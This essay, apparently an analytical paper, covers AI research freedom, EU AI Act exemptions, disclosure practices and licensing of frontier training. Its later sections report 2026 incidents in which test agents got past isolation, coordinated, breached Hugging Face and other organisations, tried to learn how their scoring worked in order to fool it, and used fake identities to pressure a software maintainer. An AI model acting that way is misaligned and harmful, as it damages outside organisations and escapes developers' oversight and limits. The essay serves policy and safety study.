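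Like Pasteur's work, research on scaling serves practical ends and adds to scientific knowledge, so a developer can fairly say that some of its commercial research is science. That doesn't reduce its duties to other people. Pasteur's vaccines had to be safe enough for the people who received them, regardless of what he learned about microbes by developing them.

### Whether the work is designed to produce general knowledge

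The Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Hoffmann's training of 400 models easily meets that definition. A single large training run made for customers is closer to engineering, but developers can also use it to test a prediction. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computing. This result is evidence about training in general as well as about GPT-4.

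A large training run can therefore pass the test at least in part, but the test is too easy. A brewery that records how its yeast behaves at a new temperature may learn something general while still making beer. The Common Rule also defines research in order to determine when research subjects need protection, not to identify activities that deserve freedom.

European data protection authorities have a more demanding test. According to Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026), the authorities' new guidelines list six factors: a systematic method, ethical standards, results that others can verify, independent researchers, an aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. Work that meets all six is presumed to be scientific research, and anyone whose work misses one must explain why it still qualifies.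 A commercial aim doesn't disqualify the work.

Outsiders can verify the Chinchilla paper's results fairly well. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues recovered data from one of its graphs and found that the published formula fitted the data poorly. A training run would be harder to verify if its developer kept the method secret, and it is doubtful that research is independent when managers choose its questions to suit a product.

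### How and on what scale people do it

Before a large training run, researchers often change one feature of a small model, keep the rest fixed and measure the difference. This is good scientific method, but tyre companies test rubber compounds the same way, so method alone can't distinguish science from engineering.

Pistillo draws on REACH, the EU regulation on chemicals, which also takes scale into account. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research on products and processes can take place in a pilot plant or in full-scale production. By analogy, "model organisms", which are models in which researchers deliberately create a fault to study it, would count as scientific research. A frontier training run looks much more like full-scale production.

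One problem, which Pistillo acknowledges, is that some work that is clearly science is also very large. The collaboration that announced the Higgs boson's discovery at the LHC had around 3,000 authors. Scale may also matter because an accident under controlled conditions should do less damage, and Pistillo suggests that this may be why the law is more lenient toward research done under those conditions. But a regulator who relies on that reason is measuring danger, and could do so without deciding what counts as science.

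### What people do with the result

A regulator could instead call a model a product if the company sells it and research if the company only studies it. How a company uses a model is easier to observe than the company's aims. Under this test, nearly all frontier models that companies release are products.

If a training run endangers people while it is under way, an inspector can't wait to see whether the company will sell the model before deciding whether the run is science or product engineering. Companies also use models for months without selling them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for about six months before releasing it. A model can have an industrial use even if nobody outside the company buys it. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, had improved the company's data centres, chip design and AI training, including the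 training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

The four tests suggest that a training run can be both science and engineering, in proportions that change during the work. Small planning experiments can be almost entirely science. Post-training that adjusts a model to customers' preferences is mostly engineering, and a record-size pre-training run involves a substantial amount of both.

### The exemptions in European law

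The EU's AI Act (2024) exempts AI systems and models that someone builds and brings into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development (Article 2(6)). It also exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service (Article 2(8)).

Pistillo reads "sole" in Article 2(6) strictly, so a model that a company both studies and sells would not qualify for the exemption. The preamble contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented research", which is exempt only until someone puts the result into service or on the market. Pistillo argues that using a system inside the company can count as putting it into service, but treats the matter as unsettled. The exemption in Article 2(8) also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as Mondaq mentions in an article on medical devices.

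The European Commission published guidelines on general-purpose models on 18 July 2025, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). They use a threshold of 10²³ computing operations in training, but exclude models that pass it and do only specialised work such as weather forecasting. (By a common rule of thumb, training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10²³ operations.) The developer of a qualifying model has duties from the start of pre-training, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The guidelines aren't binding, but Bird & Bird expects them to work as a standard in practice (*Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*).

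This seems to conflict with Article 2(8), since pre-training happens before anyone can sell the model. Pistillo separates the question of whether the Act covers a model at all from the question of what the developer of a covered model must do before releasing it. On that reading, a model that never leaves the research stage stays outside the Act, but a company that releases a model has duties that go back to the start of pre-training. A company that starts a run out of curiosity and later decides to sell the result may struggle to show that it took the required care from the start, so it would be prudent to treat any large run as a future product.

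Researchers have complained that the exemptions are too narrow. Kostov (2026) suggests that the words "sole purpose" may not protect scientific freedom enough. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act's duties could apply to AI researchers in many more cases than they realise. Suppose a university group trains a model to study medical errors and also lets a hospital use it. Research is no longer the group's sole purpose, although the research itself hasn't changed.

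Interoperable Europe, an EU website, reported in January 2026 that people affected by the AI Act had asked for more detail on the research exemptions, especially for medical products. Some guidance on medical devices has followed, but the Commission does not appear to have explained how Article 2(6) applies to frontier training.

Other laws may classify the same run differently. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Mission without definition no more?*, EU law has given scientific research special treatment for over 30 years with little formal definition. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a definition for data protection law that would include research with a commercial interest. Wyber (2026), in *What Counts as Scientific Research?*, reports that some members of the European Parliament want the definition to say that training and testing AI can count, while others want it to exclude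 the development or training of AI. British data law already accepts commercial research if it can reasonably be described as scientific, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. These definitions determine how researchers may handle personal data, and meeting one doesn't give a developer permission to endanger people.

### How developers describe the work

The companies describe themselves in both ways. In 2025 OpenAI called itself "an AI research and deployment company", and Anthropic called itself "an AI safety and research company". Anthropic also assessed whether its models could fully automate the work of its entry-level researchers. OpenAI aimed to have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

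In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal of its 2025 plan, which was to build an "intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A developer can therefore study a model, sell it and use it to help make the next one.

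Much of what AI companies call research is presumably about building better models. Pistillo tentatively reads the AI Act as treating work that improves a model's abilities or the training process as product-oriented. A company can honestly call such work research when it recruits scientists and still fall outside the Act's exemption for science, so its own description is weak evidence of how the law should treat a training run.

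### A dilemma for developers

Suppose a developer claims freedom of research for a run that could endanger outsiders. A critic can reply:

1. Training is science, product engineering, or both.
2. If it is science, the limits on hazardous experiments apply, such as containment, outside checks and a search for safer methods.
3. If it is engineering, product-safety duties apply, such as testing before sale, warnings and compensation for injuries.
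4. If it is both, the developer has both sets of duties.
5. So neither label frees the developer from duties to third parties.

This seems right as a moral argument. None of the justifications for research freedom gives scientists a general permission to endanger bystanders, and manufacturers don't have one either.

It is much weaker as a description of the law. The American limits on pathogen experiments are mostly funding conditions, and they don't cover AI training. Product-safety duties often begin only when someone sells the product. A developer could therefore face few binding limits as a researcher until it releases the model, and only then take on a manufacturer's duties. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by starting the duties at pre-training, but only for models that the AI Act covers.

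The best objection to the dilemma is that classing training as science or as product engineering still affects who must prove that a run is safe or dangerous, and what happens to someone who breaks the rules. Suppose some experts put the chance that a training run will disable a hospital's computers at 1 in 100, others put it at 1 in 100,000, and neither side can prove its case. The run goes ahead if training is protected research and the state must show that it is dangerous, but not if the model is a product like a new drug, whose maker must show that it is safe.

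The penalties differ as well. The penalty under the American pathogen policy is loss of federal funding, which would have little effect on a company that receives none. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026 (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). By November it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

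This objection shows that classification matters, since lawmakers have to choose a burden of proof and a penalty, but not that a developer may endanger people if its work is science. The label is a poor guide to choosing either one. The main reason to make the state justify restrictions on research is the fear that officials will suppress unwelcome conclusions. That fear is a good reason to protect someone who studies how a small model reasons, but not to let a company connect a powerful, untested model to outside networks. The company also holds most of the evidence about its own model, so it should usually be the one to supply that evidence.

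Requiring perfect safety would stop harmless training runs, just as it would have stopped particle colliders. Regulators should instead ask for evidence that a developer can get, such as results from tests on smaller models and from tests at intervals during the run.

### When the product is also an experiment

The Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel doubts that engineering a new technology is as separate from experimenting as the dilemma implies. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to assess its benefits and risks for society. Some effects appear only when many people use the technology, so he considers its introduction a social experiment.

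On this view, a company that sells a frontier model is continuing the experiment on a larger scale. Van de Poel proposes 16 conditions for such experiments, derived from the principles of medical ethics. For example, the experiment should be the only reasonable way to learn about the risks, and those in charge should increase its scale gradually, monitor its effects and be able to stop it. A democratically legitimate body should approve it, and the people affected should know about it and be able to withdraw.

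This arguably stretches the word "experiment", since a company that sells a model and never looks at the effects isn't intervening in order to learn. But that hardly helps the company, because it exposes people to the same uncertainty without collecting the knowledge that might have justified it. The condition about withdrawal is a bigger problem, because although a customer can cancel her subscription, a man can't withdraw from the risk that criminals will use the model to find a weakness in his bank.

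The conditions on scale and stopping are easier to apply. A developer that gives a model to 1,000 testers before offering it to 100 million people can learn from them and may still be able to switch the model off. If it publishes the model's weights for anyone to copy, it can't end the experiment, so it needs much better evidence of safety before it starts.

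## Whether secret commercial research has the same claim

Even when a training run is science, the company running it might not tell other scientists what it did or found. In *The Normative Structure of Science*, the sociologist Merton (1942) described a norm against this and called it "communism", meaning common ownership. Scientists build on one another's work, so their findings are "assigned to the community", and a discoverer can claim recognition but little else. Merton called secrecy the antithesis of this norm and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, who kept important discoveries to himself. People admired Cavendish's talent, but Aldous Huxley thought such a man "selfish and anti-social".

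Merton was describing what scientists expect of one another, and little follows from that about their freedom to do research. Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, but nobody inferred that officials could stop his experiments. Secret research has a weaker claim to freedom only if the reasons for protecting research depend on publication.

### Which justifications need publication

Most of the instrumental arguments for freedom of inquiry depend on openness, because critics can correct only the claims they can see. Merton found no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest, and thought the more likely reason fraud is rare in science is that fellow experts can check the results. He also thought the temptation to cheat grows when scientists deal mainly with laypeople, as a company does when it sells a model to the public.

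Polanyi's argument depends on scientists seeing each other's work, and Wilholt's argument about democracy depends on citizens having access to facts they need to vote sensibly, which a company may keep secret. Wilholt's case for trying many approaches depends less on publication, since a method developed in secret may still lead to a useful product. But if failures stay secret, other teams will repeat them, which is worse when the work is hazardous. Suppose five companies want to know whether a certain kind of training makes models dangerous, and each experiment carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of serious harm to outsiders. If one company runs the experiment and publishes the result, the total risk is 0.1 per cent. If all five run it separately, the total risk is about 0.5 per cent.

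If knowledge is good in itself, a secret finding has some of that value, though only a few people know it and it may be lost if the company closes.

The autonomy argument applies even to research that is never published. Someone who investigates a question for her own satisfaction is running her own life, whether or not she shares the results. But the argument is for the freedom of individuals, and commercial secrecy often restricts the individuals who do the research. An employee who wants to publish but has signed a contract not to is less free to report her findings than a professor is.

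### The argument from lost public benefit

1. Society protects research more than other business activities mainly because research produces public goods, such as tested knowledge and informed citizens.
2. Research produces these goods largely through disclosure.
3. Secret research withholds them.
4. So secret research has a weaker claim to the extra protection.

A company that keeps its research secret still has the ordinary liberty of a business, and officials need a reason to stop it. But it loses the extra weight that the German court gave to the public value of research when reviewing the rules on genetically modified crops. This matters most in close cases, where a regulator has to decide whether the knowledge is worth a small risk to outsiders.

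One reply is that secret work often reaches the public later. By 1 August 2026 OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from a then-unreleased model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the release of that model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. Outsiders could then use the model as well as read the results, and they could also correct the company. According to Scientific American, mathematicians found one of Astra's results less novel than it first appeared, because its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

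This weakens the objection to a short delay. But a company that may publish later can choose what to leave out. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noticed that the August announcement gave no count of the problems the model had failed on. Bystanders also face the danger while the experiment is running, so a paper that appears a year afterwards comes too late for them to object. Selling a useful product is not enough to earn a company the privileges of research, since bakeries and car makers do that too.

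Some people offer patents as a compromise, since an inventor gets exclusive rights for a limited time in return for disclosing how the invention works. Merton thought that patents conflicted with the scientific norm, though he noted that Einstein and others had taken some out to keep their work available to the public. Patents support the argument for disclosure more than they answer it, because the inventor has to disclose something to get the exclusive rights. A company that relies on trade secrets hasn't made that bargain. A patent also needn't include any evidence that the work was safe.

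A much better defense of secrecy is that it can prevent harm. The researchers who withheld the sequence of a new botulinum toxin were protecting the public, and a developer may have equally good reasons to withhold a technique for disabling a model's safeguards. This justifies keeping the dangerous part secret, but not the rest. If the company would publish something were no competitor able to profit from it, danger isn't the real reason for keeping it secret.

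Academics keep notes, drafts and failed ideas private, and nobody thinks this weakens their claim to freedom of inquiry. People need privacy to work through bad ideas on the way to better ones. A free society protects thinking whether or not it benefits anyone, and thinking endangers nobody. But a professor who secretly made a dangerous virus and never published the result would have no better claim than a company that did the same. The argument against secret research therefore applies to hazardous experiments, whoever does them.

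### How much frontier developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the data, computing and other resources that go into a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers gathered public information about the other six. Two researchers scored each indicator independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time. The companies could then dispute their scores.

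Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The fall since 2024 is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new and the researchers had made others stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent. The 2025 edition, which assessed models such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3, was still the latest in October 2026, when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it.

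The scores for particular subjects are more informative than the totals. These are the percentages of indicators that some of the companies satisfied:

| | Properties of training data | Computing | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 60 | 80 |
| Google | 0 | 11 | 20 | 40 |
| Meta | 20 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| xAI | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | 15 | 26 | 32 | 37 |

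Anthropic and OpenAI thus disclosed a fair amount about danger but almost nothing about how they made their models. Developers usually put such information in a system card or model card, a document that accompanies a new model. Wan and colleagues found that these documents generally leave out basic facts about the model, such as its size and design. Anthropic and OpenAI were among only four companies that tested for risks before release and published the results at release, but only IBM provided the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell how much of a good score comes from the model having seen the answers.

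The researchers suggest that copyright lawsuits and competition encourage secrecy about data and computing. These are commercial reasons, and they don't prevent disclosure, since IBM satisfied every indicator on the making of its model. (IBM's model was much smaller than the frontier ones, so it may have had less to lose.)

A company can also be more open about one model than another. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored the documentation of 39 models against criteria from the EU's AI Act. Two models whose weights OpenAI had published got 31 points out of 42, against an average of 26.9.

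Published safety results are rarer in China. The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026, Arab48 reported. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, and only nine of those 31 had results available by the time of release. The companies may have done tests that they didn't publish, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

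### The mathematical manuscripts of October 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased model had resolved more than 100 long-standing mathematical problems, but didn't say which ones. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that some mathematicians complained that the announcement lacked detail and that its claims were hard to check without proofs. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results.

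This time OpenAI disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems. It also published estimates of the computing used. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* mentions abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the groups. Many proofs came with versions in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

Almost at once, on 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had Lean versions by then. A computer can check that such a proof is valid, but mathematicians still have to judge whether the result is new or important.

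OpenAI had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the group wanted companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing behind such results. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing but withheld the prompts and the model's name. It said it was working towards releasing the model but gave no date.

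OpenAI's manuscripts give mathematicians nearly everything that open science requires, but they give AI researchers much less. A mathematician who publishes a proof doesn't have to explain how she thought of it, because other people can check the proof without knowing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* relays a report that a single AI agent, answering a single prompt, produced nearly all the results. Outsiders can't test that claim without the prompt and the model. They also can't tell from a correct proof whether OpenAI trained and tested the model safely.

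### Four kinds of disclosure

In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what information AI companies should publish, for whom, and to inform which decisions. The answers differ for results, methods, weights and safety evidence, and a company can disclose any one of these without the others.

- Results let other people use a finding and look for mistakes in it. Publishing them is usually harmless, but not if the result is a recipe for a weapon.
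- Methods let other scientists repeat the work and avoid its dead ends. They also help competitors, and a method for making a dangerous model can help someone make another.
- Model weights let anyone run, study or alter the model. But they reveal less than one might expect about how the developer made the model, and Stanford CRFM notes that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta scored in the bottom half of the index although they had published weights.
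- Safety evidence includes test results, accidents, and the precautions in place during training. This is what bystanders need most, and they need it before the experiment rather than after it.

The argument from lost public benefit is mainly about results and methods. It gives no general reason to publish weights, since critics can often test a closed model by using it, as the security company Gray Swan has done. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання* reports Gray Swan's tests of how often models exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models. Such tests reveal a good deal about a finished model, but nothing about what might have gone wrong during its training.

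### Showing the evidence to an inspector

Some safety evidence is hazardous. A report that a model can help someone design a pathogen may contain part of the design, and a description of a hole in the company's security may help a thief get in. The company could show such evidence to an inspector who has a duty of confidentiality and still publish the rest. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies already disclosed how they protected their models from theft, and they thought disclosure at this level reduced security little, if at all.

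Confidential inspection would answer the bystanders' objection better than the scientists', because it could show that a training run is safe enough to go ahead, but other scientists would still learn nothing from it. A company that satisfies the inspector and publishes nothing therefore has roughly the same claim as a careful manufacturer. To claim the further privileges of research, it would also have to publish results or methods that other people can examine.

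The inspector would need a right to look, because a company that chooses what to reveal may leave out the worst. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six previously unreported incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, including seeking credentials they weren't authorised to have. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* notes that the disclosure was voluntary and that no industry-wide standard exists. Readers can't tell whether there were other incidents that OpenAI didn't disclose. Anthropic said it planned to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems comparable to that of its own risk teams. This would be a considerable improvement, though a company that can withdraw the access still has some power over the evaluators.

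One inspector is also a poor substitute for a whole scientific community. If each expert has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a serious flaw in a safety case, there is about a 99 per cent chance that at least one of five independent experts will notice it (1 − 0.4⁵). The gain would be smaller in practice because experts share training and assumptions, but it is a reason to use several reviewers from different institutions. They could publish their conclusions, what they tested and whether they disagreed, while keeping the dangerous details confidential. People outside the company would then have some way to judge whether the inspection was thorough.

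## Training and testing that reach people outside the laboratory

Three disclosures in the summer of 2026 showed that an AI model can endanger outsiders before its release, which is a reason to inspect companies during training. In each case, people were testing AI agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools. The agents acted against organisations or individuals who had no part in the test.

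### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got past the controls, exchanged messages and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

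*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Nobody had told them to attack anyone, and many had received an impossible task by mistake. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI, the agents were wrong about the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

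The harm to Hugging Face was real but limited. OpenAI reports that agents ran their own code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to a summary quoted by the security expert Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face later found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in outside specialists. It didn't know who was responsible when it disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI connected the intrusion with the test four days later.

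The attack happened during testing, but training had already affected outsiders in a small way. On 13 May, an agent in a training run with some permitted internet access used a Hugging Face user's exposed credential to look for a missing file. Later that month, other agents obtained internet access that OpenAI had not allowed. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It thinks training may have reinforced the cheating. If so, a training run can make a later test dangerous even if nothing leaves the laboratory during training.

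The evidence about training comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and concentrated on 7–13 July. The earlier training incidents were outside their remit. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

### Three breached organisations and a software maintainer

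OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with a contractor, they could reach the internet.

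In the most serious case, Claude took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these was at a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. When Anthropic announced the incidents, it had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

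Anthropic considers this more an operational failure than a failure to make its models behave well. That view is partly convincing because the models had false information about where they were. But the oldest of the three models continued even after noting in its written reasoning that the target was real, while the newest stopped. Whether the model was confused also makes little difference to a company that loses its data.

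The third case involved a non-commercial public body, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. One agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities it had created to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

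AISI found no real-world harm, and it ended all the runs within about an hour of the alert. No agent had escaped, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. In several cases, however, AISI thought the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. The maintainer was a third party, since AISI was studying only the agents.

### Established harm and conjectured catastrophe

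In these cases, agents under test entered real companies' systems, took data and credentials, and caused people to lose time and money. None of the three organisations reported an injury. The harm could have been greater, because the agents in the Hugging Face attack gained extensive control over parts of its infrastructure. If they had altered popular software there, many of its users might have run harmful code. Hugging Face checked its published software and found it clean.

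Some people fear that a future model will escape human control and kill a great many people. One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last. OpenAI also uses the phrase "warning shot". This fear is a forecast. For it to come true, a model would have to keep running after its operators tried to stop it, have the means to do enormous damage, and use them, none of which happened in July. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Their activity fell sharply as their runs ended, and OpenAI later shut the research model down. Anthropic found no run in which Claude pursued a goal of its own or copied itself out of the company.

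The July attack makes the first steps towards such a disaster look more likely, because agents co-operated against an outsider without instructions, which one could previously have doubted they would do. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board in the main phase quickly joined in, even though agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. There is still no comparable evidence about the later steps.

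### How the danger compares with pathogen research

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that a high-containment laboratory has about a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year. AI agents have reached outsiders far more often than that. Two leading companies and a government institute all had incidents between April and July 2026. The rate per run varies so much that it is hard to generalise. At Anthropic it was 6 in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. At AISI it was 10 in 122, or about 8 per cent, and 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 model included unsanctioned actions, which is about 21 per cent. (The AISI runs weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.)

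Past outbreaks give a rough guide to the chance that a laboratory infection would start a pandemic, but nobody has such a guide for AI. Suppose there are ten serious AI incidents a year, and a catastrophe would kill a million people. The expected toll is 10 deaths a year if each incident has a 1 in 1 million chance of becoming a catastrophe, and 1,000 if the chance is 1 in 10,000. The record of 2026 is not enough to choose between these figures.

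AI agents are harder to contain than viruses in one respect, because they can search for a way out. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and the agents still found weaknesses that nobody knew about. Several barriers are even less likely to fail independently here than in Fouchier's laboratory, since an agent that gets past one may look for a way past the next. On the other hand, developers can monitor the reasoning models write down as they work. OpenAI had such monitors but wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

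Most of the damage so far was also easier to reverse than an epidemic. Operators can end a run, change passwords and rebuild servers, but nobody can recall a virus that has spread through a city. Some harms would still be permanent. Operators can't undo the theft of private data, and if a dangerous model's weights got out, shutting down the original would not remove the copies.

Like the ferret experiments, the tests had a protective purpose, since a developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding what safeguards to give it. But an agent that cheats hasn't shown whether it could do the task, so better containment can make the results more useful as well as protect bystanders. In virology, by contrast, researchers who use a safer method can often answer only part of the question.

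This makes it easier to insist on safer alternatives. OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public products can make models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Using them in every test would partly defeat the purpose of measuring what a model can do without them. Monitoring doesn't have this drawback, nor does cutting off network access when the task doesn't need it. AISI wanted its tests to be realistic, but it now intends to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. For training, a company can try smaller runs first, as OpenAI did while its largest planned run was on hold, though these may miss abilities that appear only in larger ones.

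### The argument for outside permission

People who think that developers should not decide alone could argue as follows:

1. Some training and testing of frontier models exposes outsiders to serious harm.
2. The outsiders haven't agreed to this, and many can't protect themselves.
3. Developers can't reliably judge the danger of their own work.
4. Punishment and compensation afterwards are not enough.
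5. An outside body could reduce the danger at a reasonable cost.
6. So developers should need such a body's permission before they do this work.

The first premise is true of some runs. A person who deliberately did what the agents did to Hugging Face could go to prison. But a model that is only learning to predict text, with no tools or network access, can't break into anything. The evidence therefore supports requiring permission for runs in which a highly capable model acts through tools, especially without its usual safeguards. Anyone who wants to require permission for every large training run would have to rely on the conjectured catastrophe, or show that making a capable model is itself too dangerous.

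The second premise is right about consent but only partly right about protection. Hugging Face detected the intrusion by itself, and the maintainer recognised bad code, but the organisations Anthropic contacted had noticed nothing. Hugging Face also had trouble defending itself. It first used commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

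There is good evidence for the third premise. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious activity to one of the cybersecurity tests, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Another team had seen unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Commercial pressure can't be the whole explanation, though, because AISI also misjudged the risk. It had accepted open internet access for earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. These cases are a reason to want a second opinion, but they also show that public officials can make the same mistake.

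Schneier asks why nobody has charged OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. His question bears on the fourth premise. He compares the attack to the Morris Worm, a program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers. Morris said it was an experiment, and a jury convicted him. But he released his program on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI directed the agents at Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would find it harder to prove intent.

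A civil lawsuit might work better for a breach of this size, since OpenAI could afford to pay. It would be inadequate after a much larger disaster, for the same reasons as with an escaped virus. METR, the evaluation organisation where two of the three investigators work, wants independent researchers to examine such incidents in more depth. According to The Decoder, they would ask whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months. An inquiry could prevent a repetition, but only after the first victim has been harmed.

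The fifth premise is the least certain. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, the commentator Lorica (2026) asks who would set the criteria and decide whether an internal model is safe enough to help develop its successor. Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic, arguing in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits which outsiders can verify and audit can cover a developer's work before release as well as the release itself.

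An inspector would probably have approved OpenAI's isolated environment, because the company had tested it and its weaknesses were unknown. But she could have asked whether anyone was monitoring the runs, who had the authority to stop them, and whether the tasks were possible. These questions don't require a theory about superhuman machines. Anthropic's problem was simpler, and the company accepts that checking the internet connections before the tests could have revealed it.

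The argument therefore supports a fairly narrow requirement. An outside body could license a laboratory and its procedures for high-risk runs, much as a regulator approves a containment laboratory, without having to approve each run. Licensing would need the usual safeguards of a permit system, such as deadlines, stated reasons for decisions, and appeals.

### The case against

Lorica thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely and prefers to apply existing laws to particular uses of AI. He also points out that a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, needs a clear definition. For example, it is unclear whether it would cover a coding agent that improves a training program. These are good objections to stopping all large training runs, because officials shouldn't be able to halt research merely by describing a disaster. But they are weak objections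 to compulsory monitoring of tests on hacking, because the established harm is enough to justify that monitoring.

Rules may also favour large firms. If getting a licence cost $5 million, it would take 0.5 per cent of the budget for a $1 billion training run but half the budget for a $10 million one. A regulator could exempt models below a certain level of ability, but this may not work for long, because OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to soon be as capable as those in the July attack. Small groups would then either do dangerous work without a licence or pay a cost that mainly large companies can afford. Publicly funded inspections would help, but taxpayers would then be subsidising risky work.

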